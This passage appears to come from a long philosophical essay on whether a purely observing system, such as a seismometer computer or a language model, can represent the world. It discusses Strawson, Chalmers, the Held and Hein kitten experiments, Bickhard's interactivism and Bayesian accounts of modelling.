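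Strawson explains his own view with two people, Lucy and Louis, who have exactly similar experiences of thinking about a moose called Mandy. Lucy has seen Mandy, or pictures of her. Louis has never had any contact with a moose, and a freak brainstorm caused his experience. Only Lucy's thought is about Mandy, although Louis thinks his is about a real animal too. So a thought about a particular thing needs the right causes as well as experience.

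But causes aren't enough either, because the causes of Lucy's thought also include light waves and activity in her optic nerve. Strawson says her thought is about Mandy, rather than these other causes, because she *takes* her experience to be of Mandy. This taking is part of what he calls cognitive experience, the conscious character of understanding and thinking as opposed to that of seeing colours or hearing sounds. For example, the experience of hearing "I'm reading *War and Peace*" differs from that of hearing nonsense words, and not only in the sounds. Strawson says that if someone stares at a scene until it becomes just an array of colours that he doesn't take to be anything, his experience isn't about anything. On this view, a machine with only bare sensations wouldn't have experiences about anything.

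The main objection is that taking an experience to be of Mandy already looks like representing Mandy. If so, Strawson's explanation of aboutness presupposes it. He imagines a critic who calls his view "magic" and asks how the quality of an experience could settle what it is about, and he answers "it just can". He thinks that cognitive experience is a basic fact, like vision or pain, and that there is nothing further to explain. Some explanations have to stop somewhere, but his stops at what a theory of aboutness was supposed to explain. Millikan at least explains what makes a state about one cause and not another.

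Strawson's view also has an awkward consequence for beliefs. In dreamless sleep, Louis still believes that water is wet, but he isn't experiencing anything. Strawson suggests that the sleeping Louis has no state with mental content, just as a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet has no music in it while it sits on the shelf. Louis still has the belief because his brain can produce the right conscious thoughts. Strawson says that this is an intuition and not an argument.

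Searle tried to avoid this consequence. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he accepted that there are unconscious beliefs and desires, but held that an unconscious state can have intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. His argument starts from the fact that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thought that no facts about neurons or behaviour could determine whether a desire was for water or for H₂O. In his view, only conscious thought presents the stuff *as* water, so an unconscious desire is for water only because it could become conscious.

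According to Searle, an unconscious mental state consists "entirely in the existence of purely neurophysiological phenomena" while it is unconscious. If neurons can't by themselves make a desire about water, it is unclear how a sleeping person's desire can be about water while they sleep. If Searle replies that the state's ability to produce a conscious thought is enough, then its content depends on what it can produce, and he needs a further reason why the product has to be a conscious thought and not an action such as a trip to the tap.

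Some mental processes that never become conscious also seem to have content. Strawson gives the example of a hypnotist who tells someone to leaf through every book in the room the following Sunday. On Sunday, the person may well be convinced that he has left something important in one of the books. An unconscious process has apparently produced a belief that would explain his urge, and it is natural to suppose that the process was somehow about leafing through the books. Strawson says that people who limit content to consciousness can treat this process as no different from those in a pocket calculator. That view is consistent, but it leaves rather a mystery as to why the belief fits the urge so well.

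Searle's and Strawson's views have much the same result for a machine without experience. Searle would say that if the seismometer computer could never be conscious, none of its states could ever be about earthquakes. Strawson would say that its states are either about nothing or about all of their causes indiscriminately. Adding motors to the computer wouldn't change either man's mind. But if a machine did have the right kind of experience, the lack of motors or even a screen wouldn't matter. Strawson thinks it would be foolish to claim that no artificial machine could ever have experience.

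The Weather Watchers are in a way the reverse of the man in the Chinese room, who behaves as if he understood Chinese but has no experience of understanding it. Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, suggests the terms "b-understanding" for behaving as if one understands and "e-understanding" for experiencing as if one does. He thinks the question of which is real understanding eventually becomes a verbal one. Strawson comes close to agreeing about robots, since he is "quite certain" that he has no factual disagreement with people who say robots' states have intentionality. But he thinks the line between things that have experience and things that don't is about as deep as any line in nature, so using one word for both would hide it.

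### Thinkers with no senses at all

The Weather Watchers can see the sky, but the "pure thinkers" that Chalmers (2023) imagines in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* have never been able to sense anything and don't even have mental images. A precursor is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna says the man would still affirm that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the man has senses but isn't using them.

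Chalmers wants to refute the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think either that we haven't really conceived of it or that conceivability is a bad guide to possibility in this case.

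The most important objection to the possibility of a pure thinker, one without senses, would be that thinking has a hidden essence. All human thinking may involve some underlying state that requires senses, much as all water turned out to be H₂O. The pure thinker would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking isn't so tied to human beings, and that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking. He also finds no plausible candidate for the hidden state.

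He considers theories on which thought depends on sensory experience, relations to the environment, active use of tools, the body or movement. His reply to each is roughly that there may be good evidence that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all do. The concept of red probably involves the experience of seeing red, but the concept of two probably doesn't involve any sensory experience. Putnam gave good reasons to think that nobody can have the concept of water without some connection to water, but those reasons don't apply to "two plus two is four".

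Chalmers says his arguments work just as well against the thesis that thinking requires sensorimotor capacities, which involve movement as well as sensation. He grants that arithmetic may require mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires the ability to move a body. If he is right, acting on the world can't be necessary for every thought. He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive and that someone might yet find an essential connection between thought and action.

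Showing that arithmetic needs no body would not show that a creature could think about rain without being able to act, because thoughts about physical things might still require a body. Strawson's Weather Watchers test that claim more directly, because they can perceive the weather, which is physical.

Chalmers uses the case of a pure thinker to argue that a lack of senses doesn't by itself stop a language model from thinking. A pure thinker could use concepts such as cause, law, object and truth, so it could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts, or that quantities in the world obey certain equations. But Chalmers grants that it couldn't fully grasp red, pain or loudness, and that it could understand space only as a mathematical structure. Arguably it couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, because it has no causal connection with them. At most, it could use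 a description such as "the person with such-and-such characteristics".

A Weather Watcher has most of what the pure thinker lacks. It can see a particular cloud and think "that one will bring rain", and the cloud is among the causes of its thought. On Chalmers's account, its remaining limits would be in concepts tied to bodily action, such as walking and dancing. It might know exactly what a storm looks like but only partly understand what it is to run for shelter.

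## Kittens that saw the world without moving themselves

Strawson's Weather Watchers think of the world as laid out in space, though they can't move. Whether a real animal could learn to do this without moving itself is a question for experiment. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known attempt to answer it.

Held and Hein wanted two kittens to see much the same things while only one of them walked. They built a small carousel inside a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness at one end of a bar and walked freely. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end, and a linkage moved the basket to match the first kitten's turns and steps, so both had equivalent views. The passive kitten could move its legs, but doing so did not move the basket.

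Eight of the ten pairs had lived in darkness until the active kitten was strong enough to pull the other. The remaining two pairs had spent some hours each day looking around the laboratory in holders that stopped them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in the carousel and the rest of the time in the dark.

Held and Hein lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table to see if it stretched out its paws before touching anything, as a normal kitten does. They moved an object quickly towards its face to see if it blinked. They also put it on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far beneath the other. The active kittens stretched out their paws, blinked and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens didn't stretch out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

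Nothing was obviously wrong with the passive kittens' eyes. Their pupils narrowed in bright light, and they could follow a moving object. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, they passed the tests too. They may have been learning more or less from scratch in that time, rather than recovering rapidly as is often said, since the active kittens had needed an average of only about thirty hours in the carousel.

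### Seeing a drop and knowing what to do about it

Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour. This claim is narrower than saying that the passive kittens couldn't see depth. All three tests required the kittens to move in response to something they saw, so a kitten that saw the drop but had never connected what it saw with the movement of its own feet would have failed them. Similarly, someone who had learned French only from the radio might do badly in a test that scored only her speech.

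One of the further experiments that Hein, Held and a colleague ran in 1970 fits this rival reading rather well. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kitten then passed the tests with the first eye open but failed them with the other. It seems to have learned a connection between one eye and its legs. The failure can't have been due to a general fear of moving, since the same kitten had moved normally a moment earlier. And if walking had taught it a general grasp of depth, one might expect that to help whichever eye was open.

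The connections were also specific to particular movements. Kittens that had never seen their own paws could use their eyes to guide their walking, and they stretched their paws out towards a surface, but they couldn't aim them. Someone who thinks that seeing depth just consists in such connections can accept all of this and say that a kitten has to learn to see depth with each eye separately. So the experiments don't decide between the two readings. That would take a test of depth vision that didn't depend on the kitten having learned to guide a movement.

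A more mundane explanation is that the passive kittens were bored. Richard Walk and his colleagues tested this in 1988, after other researchers had struggled to replicate the original result. Some of their kittens couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could drive by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep one. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not.

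Walk's team concluded that attention mattered rather than walking. Their conclusion about walking is convincing, but the kittens watching the cars weren't pure observers. They moved their heads a great deal, and when a head moves sideways, nearby things shift across the view more than distant ones, which provides good information about depth. The effects of attention and head movement are hard to separate, because a kitten that couldn't look around would probably have lost interest in the cars.

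Held found a similar pattern in people. In one experiment with Hein, participants looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything to one side, then tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the prism if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter had moved it for them. People wearing prisms also adapted by walking around, but not by riding in a wheelchair, even one they propelled themselves. Controlling their own motion was evidently not enough, and Held thought that people had to practise the specific movement they were relearning.

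Other laboratories found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, or without moving at all, for instance by noticing that a hand wasn't where it felt like it was. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that movement matters only "because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered". If he was right, a system that got the same information another way would do just as well. This question is still open for networks trained on video, which learn from cameras they did not control.

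### Seeing as a skill

Some philosophers and psychologists draw a much stronger conclusion than Held did. In 1991 Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch cited the kittens as support for the view that we see objects through the visual guidance of action, not by extracting features from an image. The philosopher Alva Noë also discusses the experiment in his book *Action in Perception* (2004). In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he summarises the book's main idea as "perceiving is a way of acting" and compares perception to a blind person tapping around a cluttered room with a stick.

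The theory behind this slogan comes from *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001). It starts from "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules that connect movements with changes in what the senses receive. When you walk forwards, the image on your retina expands, and when you blink, it goes blank. Sounds do neither, but turning your head changes the difference between the times they reach your two ears. O'Regan and Noë hold that such rules make seeing different from hearing, and that the nerve signals from the eye and the ear don't differ in any way that could explain it.

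Other rules concern the things we look at. A coin looks elliptical when it tilts, and a jug's handle disappears from view when the jug turns round. On this view, seeing the jug as a jug means knowing how it would look from elsewhere. This is practical knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and most people could put little of it into words. O'Regan and Noë compare it to the "mastery" of a missile that tracks an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts right, and a working guidance system accounts for this. If the system breaks down, the camera may still register the plane, but the missile can no longer use the picture properly.

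O'Regan and Noë hold that an animal sees only if it is exploring its surroundings and exercising this kind of mastery. To be aware of what it sees, it must also use that mastery in thinking and planning. They apply the same conditions to machines, so they allow that a robot could see. But a computer with a fixed camera and no outputs would fail the condition for seeing, however well it could predict the next picture.

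The experiment fits this account but gives little reason to prefer it. The passive kittens received the same images as the active kittens but had no chance to learn how the images depended on their own steps. However, we would expect the same result if movement only trained the visual system, or if the passive kittens saw depth but couldn't use it.

One of O'Regan and Noë's own examples also raises doubt about how much it matters that the movement is one's own. If your eye moves along a very long straight line, the stimulation on the retina doesn't change, because every part of the line is alike. They point out that this would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so the brain could use the lack of change to recognise straightness whatever code it uses. But a camera's image would also stay the same if somebody else slid the camera along the line. The perceptual psychologist James Gibson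 thought for similar reasons that passive movement should be enough for learning about the environment, though voluntary movement might help to direct attention.

When you move yourself, you also know which way you meant to move. Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous moving patterns. What they saw depended on whether they had moved their own heads, an experimenter had moved them, or they had pushed themselves along in a wheelchair, even though the pattern reaching the eye was the same. So the brain uses its own commands to move when it interprets what it sees. This is good evidence that action affects human vision from moment to moment, and not only in infancy. But it concerns how people interpret ambiguous patterns, so it doesn't follow that a creature without such commands would see nothing.

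This theory is also a risky basis for arguing that *representing* the world requires action, because O'Regan and Noë deny that seeing consists in having a representation inside the head. They say the outside world serves as its own representation, which we consult by looking. Even if they are right about vision, the question of what makes an inner state about a cup or a cliff still arises for beliefs and memories, which we can have with our eyes shut.

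### Recognising actions one has never performed

Other studies examine whether people can represent an action they have never been able to perform. They test the theory of motor simulation, which says that we understand other people's actions by covertly imitating them. The theory became popular after the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in a macaque's brain that respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done. If the theory is right, someone born without arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs.

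*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reported eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variability, these people could recognise, predict and remember arm movements as efficiently as everyone else. They also showed a bias that researchers had taken as a sign of motor simulation. Like other people, they tended to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it was, unless getting there would be awkward for a human body.

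The study had only five such participants, and the researchers later changed their minds about part of it. In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. The participants saw a third of a second of each mime, then longer and longer clips. All five did as well as the controls. Another experiment showed an actor only as 12 dots of light at his main joints. Three of the five had particular trouble with arm actions, while the other two did slightly better on arm actions than on others, compared with the controls. The original paper cited those two as proof that vision alone could be enough, even with so little visual information.

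Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, re-examined these results. About 30 per cent of ordinary people would have shown a larger advantage for arm actions than those two did, so the two might still have done better if they had had arms. The researchers tested three more people and compared all eight with the original 27 controls. They again recognised the mimes without difficulty. With the dots, the seven who had legs typically recognised 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 others, against 14 and 17 for the controls. The eighth, who had neither typical arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds. When the researchers showed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

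Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that we normally recognise a familiar action by sight, and that covert imitation helps when the view is poor. This is a sensible reading, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The participants "born without upper limbs" varied widely. One of the original five had normal, working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, so she had presumably done many things with her fingers. Eight people are also too few to rule out a modest effect on speed, and they may have compensated by becoming unusually good at seeing movement.

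Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. People are slower to say whether a picture shows a left or a right hand if their own hand would find the position hard to reach, as *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains, which suggests that they imagine moving it. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors in this task than either two-handed people or amputees. But people born without a hand have also never seen that hand on their own body, so the errors might come from this lack of visual experience rather than from never having moved the hand. However, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysed faces recognise other people's expressions perfectly well. It calls this an "existence proof" that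 vision alone can be enough, while allowing that most people may still use motor simulation.

In *The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments*, people with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, estimated how long a healthy young man would take to move back and forth between two targets. Their estimates were longer than other people's, but rose by about the same amount as the task got harder. Those who couldn't move at all by the study's measure did no differently from those who could move a little. They thought the young man was slower, but that seems a poor reason to deny that their estimates were about his movements.

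### What no kitten could show

None of the people in these studies was anything like a Weather Watcher. Even those born without arms have turned towards a noise, followed a ball with their eyes and asked for things. The studies make it hard to believe that we can represent only the actions we can perform, but they don't show whether someone who had never acted at all could represent anything.

Raising an animal that never moved wouldn't settle this either. If it failed every test, that might be because acting is part of representing, or because an animal's brain needs exercise to develop. The brain also needs food to develop, but nobody thinks eating is part of representing a cliff. If the animal passed, it would have had to act to do so, and someone who thinks representing requires acting could say that its states became about the cliff when it began to use them.

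Researchers could avoid that reply by recording from the kitten's brain instead of testing its behaviour. They might find cells that fired only when there was a drop ahead. But this would be a correlation, and Dretske's bacteria show that a correlation is not enough to establish what a state represents. The cells might represent the drop, the pattern of light that drops produce, or nothing. To say which, we would first need an account of representation, and Mark Bickhard and his opponents disagree about whether that account should mention action.

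## Bickhard's case that passive systems cannot represent

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, holds that a system cannot represent anything just by processing inputs, however elaborate the processing. In his view, which he calls interactivism, a system represents the world only by anticipating how its own interactions with the world would go. If he is right, a machine that only observes has no states that are about the world. Unlike Searle, he thinks a program could help a machine represent the world, and he has described how to build a machine that does.

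### Codes and their readers

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard starts from Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S, which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. The dots get their meaning from the letter, and only for someone who already knows the letter, the dots and the rule connecting them. Bickhard calls this kind of representation an encoding. One encoding can get its content from another, but the chain has to end somewhere. If the last representation, X, is also an encoding, no further representation can supply its content. We can say only that X represents whatever X represents, which gives it no content. Bickhard concludes that encodingism, his name for the assumption that all representations are encodings, is incoherent.

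Most of his opponents would say that X doesn't need to borrow its content, because it gets it from a physical connection with the world. Bickhard replies that natural connections also need someone to interpret them. His example in *Interactivism* is a count, taken in a mine, of particles from the sun called neutrinos. The count varies with fusion in the sun by natural law, but a physicist can learn about fusion from it only because she can already think about neutrinos, fusion and the link between them. Similarly, a scientist may say that some activity in a frog's eye encodes a certain pattern of light because she can observe both and notice that they occur together, but the frog has only the activity.

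Nothing about a passive system's activity shows what that activity corresponds to. Supporters of indicator theories already have trouble saying which of a state's many causes it represents. Bickhard thinks the problem is worse than they realise, because the system itself would have to pick out the right cause, and it could do so only if it could already represent that cause.

This last step is doubtful. Morse code needs a reader because people use it to communicate, but a state in a frog's brain can function without one. Bickhard is right that a correspondence can't inform the frog that the correspondence exists. But this would keep correspondences from being representations only if a system had to know what its states represent. Bickhard can't require that, because the frog in his own theory doesn't know what its states represent either.

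### Mistakes that make a difference inside

Bickhard has a better argument, which is about error. In *Interaction and Representation*, he says that a representation must be capable of being wrong in a way that the system itself could detect, which he calls "system detectable error". Animals learn from their mistakes, and they couldn't do so if a mistake never made a difference inside them.

Bickhard argues that we can detect errors in how we represent the world when something we expected doesn't happen. He accepts the old sceptical argument that we can't check a picture of the world against the world itself, because we would have to step outside ourselves to compare them. But he rejects the argument's assumption that representing the world means having such a picture.

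He then uses the requirement against his rivals. Suppose a frog flicks its tongue at a pebble. For Millikan, this is a mistake because of how the state behind the flick helped the frog's ancestors, but the frog has no access to its ancestry. For Fodor, it is a mistake because pebbles produce that state only because flies do, and the frog can't work that out either. Bickhard also offers a counterexample to Fodor. A poison may trigger a cell by imitating one of the body's own chemical signals. The poison's effect depends on the real signal's effect, and not the other way around, but nobody thinks the cell represents anything.

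The objection about ancestry confuses what makes a state wrong with how an animal finds out that it is wrong. A frog might spit out a pebble because it tastes wrong, without knowing anything about evolution. Someone can discover that her watch is slow by missing a train, without knowing what gives the watch the function of telling time. So Millikan can agree that animals detect their errors and still say that history determines what counts as an error.

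The requirement may also be too strong. Animals learn from mistakes, so they can check some of their representations, but it does not follow that every representation must be checkable. A person can believe that it rained on a certain hill on a certain day ten thousand years ago, with no hope of finding out. But Bickhard asks only that errors be detectable in principle, and his requirement is more plausible for the simplest representations, from which the others might be built. Even if we grant the requirement, we still need to know whether a system must act to meet it.

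### A robot that pushes things

*How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* describes a machine that would meet the requirement. One part interacts with the surroundings and finishes in one of two internal states, A or B. Another part uses the result to decide what to do next. Bickhard's design is abstract, but we can imagine a small robot that pushes whatever it bumps into. It finishes in state A if the thing gives way and in state B if it doesn't. The two states sort the robot's surroundings into two kinds, but the robot has no description of either kind. Curtains and swing doors would both produce A. In Bickhard's terms, the robot so far has contact with its surroundings but no content about them.

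The robot is now given a goal, which Bickhard labels G202. In this example, the goal is to charge its battery. While the goal is active, state A makes the robot carry out strategy S27, pushing forwards, and state B makes it carry out strategy S433, following the obstacle round to the left. State A now indicates that S27 will work here. The indication can be false. If the curtain hangs in front of a wall, the robot will keep pushing without reaching the charger, and its battery reading will not rise. The failure registers inside the robot, so no observer has to compare its states with the room.

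Bickhard would be explaining representation by representation if the robot had to represent the charger in order to expect to reach it. To avoid this circularity, he requires the expected outcome to be a state of the robot itself, such as a rising battery reading. The program can pick out this state with one pointer, which is a stored address, and the routine for pushing with another. The robot then either enters the expected state or doesn't, and either result can affect what it does next.

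S27 leads to a rising reading only if the surroundings meet certain conditions. For example, there must be no wall behind the curtain, and the charger must be switched on. The indication is true when these conditions hold. The robot has no list of them, but Bickhard says that it represents them implicitly.

Animals often need to choose between several such indications. A frog might have one fly to its left, another to its right and a worm in front of it, while the shadow of a hawk gives it a reason to jump into the water. It has to keep track of its options without acting on them all, and choose by the outcomes it anticipates. On this account, the frog's eye has to be sensitive to flies, but the frog represents "potentialities for tongue-flicking-and-eating" rather than flies.

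### From tongue-flicking to toy blocks

Human beings represent objects, such as flies, as well as opportunities to interact with them, so Bickhard must explain how interactions give rise to representations of objects. He borrows his explanation from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. One interaction can make another possible, and in a complex animal these possibilities form a large web. A child can look at a toy block, turn it, drop it or chew it, and each of these can lead to any other, sometimes through a third. For example, turning the block lets her see its hidden side. These possibilities also survive many changes. If she puts the block in a box and leaves the room, she can come back, open the box and do everything she could do before, but not if someone burns the block. Bickhard proposes that a child's simplest representation of an object is a group of possible interactions that connect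 with each other and survive many changes together.

Bickhard explains numbers by adding a second system that interacts with the first. If the first system repeats an action three times, the number three is a property of what that system did, not necessarily of anything in its surroundings, and the second system could represent this property. He offers this explanation and the one about blocks only as sketches, to show that the theory isn't obviously unable to deal with numbers and objects. The explanation about blocks is quite plausible for things that children can handle, but it is harder to extend to a star, which looks much the same whatever the child does.

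An engineer gave the robot its goal, G202, so its failure to charge may be an error only from the engineer's point of view. Bickhard answers with the example of a candle flame. The flame's heat keeps the wick hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air, so the flame helps to keep itself going. A chemical bath, by contrast, may continue only because something outside it keeps supplying the chemicals. Bickhard says that a process has a function in a system if it helps to keep the system going, whatever anyone thinks of it. In *The interactivist model* (2009), he defends the more general claim that standards of success and failure can arise from physical facts, against Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is".

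This kind of function doesn't depend on history, so a lion that popped into existence a moment ago would have a heart with a function, and Swampman could presumably have thoughts straight away. A robot that finds its own charger is somewhat like the flame because it helps keep itself running, while one whose owner plugs it in every night is more like the bath.

### A machine that predicts its next input

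The seismometer computer from earlier sections has no outputs, but it too can register errors when it compares its prediction of an earthquake's slower waves with the signal that arrives. Suppose it also adjusts how it predicts whenever the two differ. As in the robot, one internal state indicates that another will follow. The second state either occurs or doesn't, and the result affects later processing. The prediction also comes true only if the surroundings are suitable. Unlike the robot, the computer doesn't have to do anything to bring about the outcome it predicts.

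Bickhard discusses a similar idea in *Toward a Model of Functional Brain Processes*, where he criticises the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. In the version he considers, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed, each level of the brain predicts the signals from the level below and passes on what it failed to predict. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* explains that on this theory the brain has two ways to make its predictions match the world. It can find a better prediction, or it can act to make the input fit its existing prediction, which a pure observer cannot do.

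One of Bickhard's objections to Friston's theory is that it treats sensory inputs as encodings from the start. This may be a fair criticism of Friston, but we can describe the seismometer computer without assuming that its inputs represent anything. They only have to match or fail to match the expected state, as the robot's battery reading does.

Another objection is that animals want more than accurate predictions. Suppose a rat hears a tone before every shock from the floor. If it cared only about prediction, it could correctly expect the shock and stay where it was. People could likewise make their inputs very predictable by sitting in a dark room. Friston can reply that evolution has given us a built-in expectation that we won't be in the dark, but Bickhard points out that people sometimes seek darkness to sleep or hide, and each exception then needs another built-in expectation. Bickhard's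 own explanation is that the rat's brain can't get used to pain as it can to a steady noise, so its internal processes will go as anticipated only if the rat avoids the shock.

These are good reasons to doubt that prediction explains everything an animal does, but they don't affect the point about representation, because a rat's expectation of a shock could be true even if the rat stayed on the grid and waited for it.

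Bickhard's main reply is that a representation anticipates the system's own activity rather than its inputs. But he concedes that where the only relevant activity is registering inputs, anticipating it "converges extensionally with prediction of inputs", meaning that the two descriptions apply to the same cases. He also says that the anticipating process is what represents. Together, these claims suggest that a machine that only registers inputs, and anticipates how that will go, does represent something. Bickhard doesn't draw this conclusion. In *Interactivism*, he says that representation is inherently embodied because only an embodied agent can interact with its environment.

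The same chapter, however, describes passive input processing as the "limit case" of interaction, in which the outputs are null. In the chapter's account, such processing gives a system contact with its surroundings, just as pushing puts the robot in state A. If receiving an input counts as an interaction when it supplies contact, it should presumably also count when a system anticipates its result. A cat beside a mousehole expects a mouse to come out if the cat waits, and this expectation can be wrong even though waiting does nothing to the mouse.

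Bickhard could answer that the cat has other options. He introduced indications to explain how an agent chooses what to do, and a machine that can only receive signals has nothing to choose. This is a reasonable point about why such states evolved, but some pure observers do have choices. For example, a battery-powered computer connected to a seismometer could switch most of itself off after the fast waves arrive, then wake when it expects the slower ones. If it wakes too early, it wastes power, and it can register that the waves haven't come. It never affects an earthquake, but it chooses what to do next based on what it expects, and Bickhard says that the only function a representation could have inside a system is to select "the system's further internal activities".

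The battery also makes the machine a little more like the flame, since good predictions help keep it running. A computer that runs on mains electricity is more like the chemical bath. Its predictions do nothing to keep it going, so Bickhard could say that a failed prediction is only a difference between two signals and not an error for the computer. This is a serious argument, but it applies equally to a robot arm that moves boxes while someone else supplies the power. It requires a system to have something at stake, which is different from requiring it to act on the world it represents.

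Bickhard argues that a representation has to anticipate something and be open to correction, but he largely assumes that what it anticipates must be the result of an action. On his theory, action doesn't tie a state more firmly to the outside world either. A recording could give the seismometer computer the same input as an earthquake, but the robot predicts only a change in its own battery reading, and a good enough simulator could produce that too. Bickhard accepts that interactive representations don't uniquely specify what they represent, and even considers this a strength, so he can't dismiss the computer's predictions on the grounds that they would fit a recording as well as an earthquake.

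### "A trained transduction"

Bickhard has applied his view to neural networks, mainly those that learn to sort inputs into classes. In *How to Build a Machine*, he says that training gives such a network correspondences between patterns of activity and categories in the world, but that only its designers, users and observers know what the correspondences are. In *Interactivism*, he calls the resulting state just "a trained transduction", which treats the network like a sense organ that turns light into nerve signals. In his own machine, a network could still sort the surroundings into A and B, but it would represent nothing until the machine used the result to indicate what it could do next.

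By his own standard, this is a fair verdict on a network that sorts photographs. Its errors during training are differences from labels that people have supplied, and after training it can label a fox as a cat without ever receiving any sign that it was wrong. A network that learns to predict the next frame of a video is a harder case, because the next frame supplies the correction. But usually a separate training program compares the prediction with the frame and adjusts the network, and this stops when training stops. Bickhard could therefore deny that the finished network detects any errors. His denial would be less convincing if the network kept learning while in use, or if the training program counted as part of the system.

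Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw on Bickhard's work to argue against computational theories of consciousness. They say that carrying out a computation doesn't make a physical mechanism's states matter to the mechanism itself, and they agree with Searle that a robot body wouldn't help. Bickhard was more hopeful about machines in his early papers. His design consists of goals, strategies and pointers, and he thought its principles were easy to build in, though interesting cases would be complex.

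Gregoromichelaki (2025) cites Bickhard in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, in a discussion more closely related to language models. She argues that recent advances in AI and language processing are a reason to stop thinking of agents, artificial or living, as manipulators of internal symbols, and to study the changing processes that connect them with their surroundings.

Bickhard's theory would probably treat a language model differently depending on how people use it. A model that has only learned to predict text from a fixed collection is in much the same position as the video network. But suppose a program uses the model to edit software, expects a test to pass, and tries something else when the test fails. Like the robot, this program chooses an action, anticipates the result and registers a failure. Bickhard could still ask whether anything is at stake for the program.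 Even if something is, the frog's case suggests that the program's states would at first be about what it can do with the files. It would need something like the child's web of possibilities before it could represent the things the files describe.

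## A machine that counts coin tosses: a mathematical account of modelling

Bickhard denies that a match between a machine's states and the world is enough for the states to represent anything. To judge this claim, we need to know what such a match would be. A tide table models the tides in some sense, and several mathematical theories are attempts to define this relation and when it holds between a physical machine and something outside it.

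Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, made what he called the modelling relation central to *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), a book he had drafted in 1979. The relation holds between a natural system, such as the sea in a harbour, where one state causes the next, and a formal system, such as a set of equations, where one statement follows from another. We encode the sea's state by measuring the water level, calculate with the equations, and decode the result as a forecast of high water at four o'clock. The equations model the sea if such forecasts keep matching what the sea does. Mathematicians then say that the diagram of the two routes, one through the sea and the other through the equations, "commutes". We decide how close the match must be. *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?*, a commentary on Rosen, calls accepting or rejecting a model "a very subjective enterprise".

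Rosen was mainly interested in organisms, which he thought contain predictive models and use the predictions to control what they do now. A machine that only observes might also contain a predictive model, but it would have no behaviour to control.

A match between a machine's states and states of the world is also easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know is that some relation puts three things in a circle, so that each leads to the next. Any three things satisfy that description, including three spoons in a drawer, because we can always define a relation that puts them in a circle. We would therefore know only how many things there are. To know more, we would have to know which relation it is, for example that each thing *causes* the next, and that goes beyond structure.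 Similarly, being able to pair a machine's states with states of the world is very weak evidence that the machine models the world.

### States, beliefs and Bayes' rule

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) proposed a stricter test for when we can consistently describe a physical system as having beliefs about something hidden from it. Their approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but they look at the system's internal states as well as its behaviour.

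The account starts with a machine that needs no outputs. The machine has a set of internal states *Y*, a set of possible inputs *S*, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the input.

An interpretation adds a set *H* of hypotheses about the hidden variable, an assumed model *φ* and an interpretation map *ψ*, none of which is part of the machine. The model gives the probability *φ*(*s* | *h*) of receiving input *s* if hypothesis *h* is true. The map assigns a belief to each state of the machine. Under this interpretation, a machine in state *y* gives hypothesis *h* the probability *ψ*(*h* | *y*).

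The belief has to change in the right way when an input arrives. Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives *s* and moves to *y*′. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then requires that

*ψ*(*h* | *y*′) = *ψ*(*h* | *y*) × *φ*(*s* | *h*) / *p*(*s* | *y*)

where *p*(*s* | *y*) is how probable the input was according to the old belief. So there are two routes here as well. We can let the machine change state and then look up its new belief, or look up its old belief and revise it by Bayes' rule. The interpretation is consistent if both routes give the same answer for every state and input. A more general version covers hidden variables that change over time, such as the weather.

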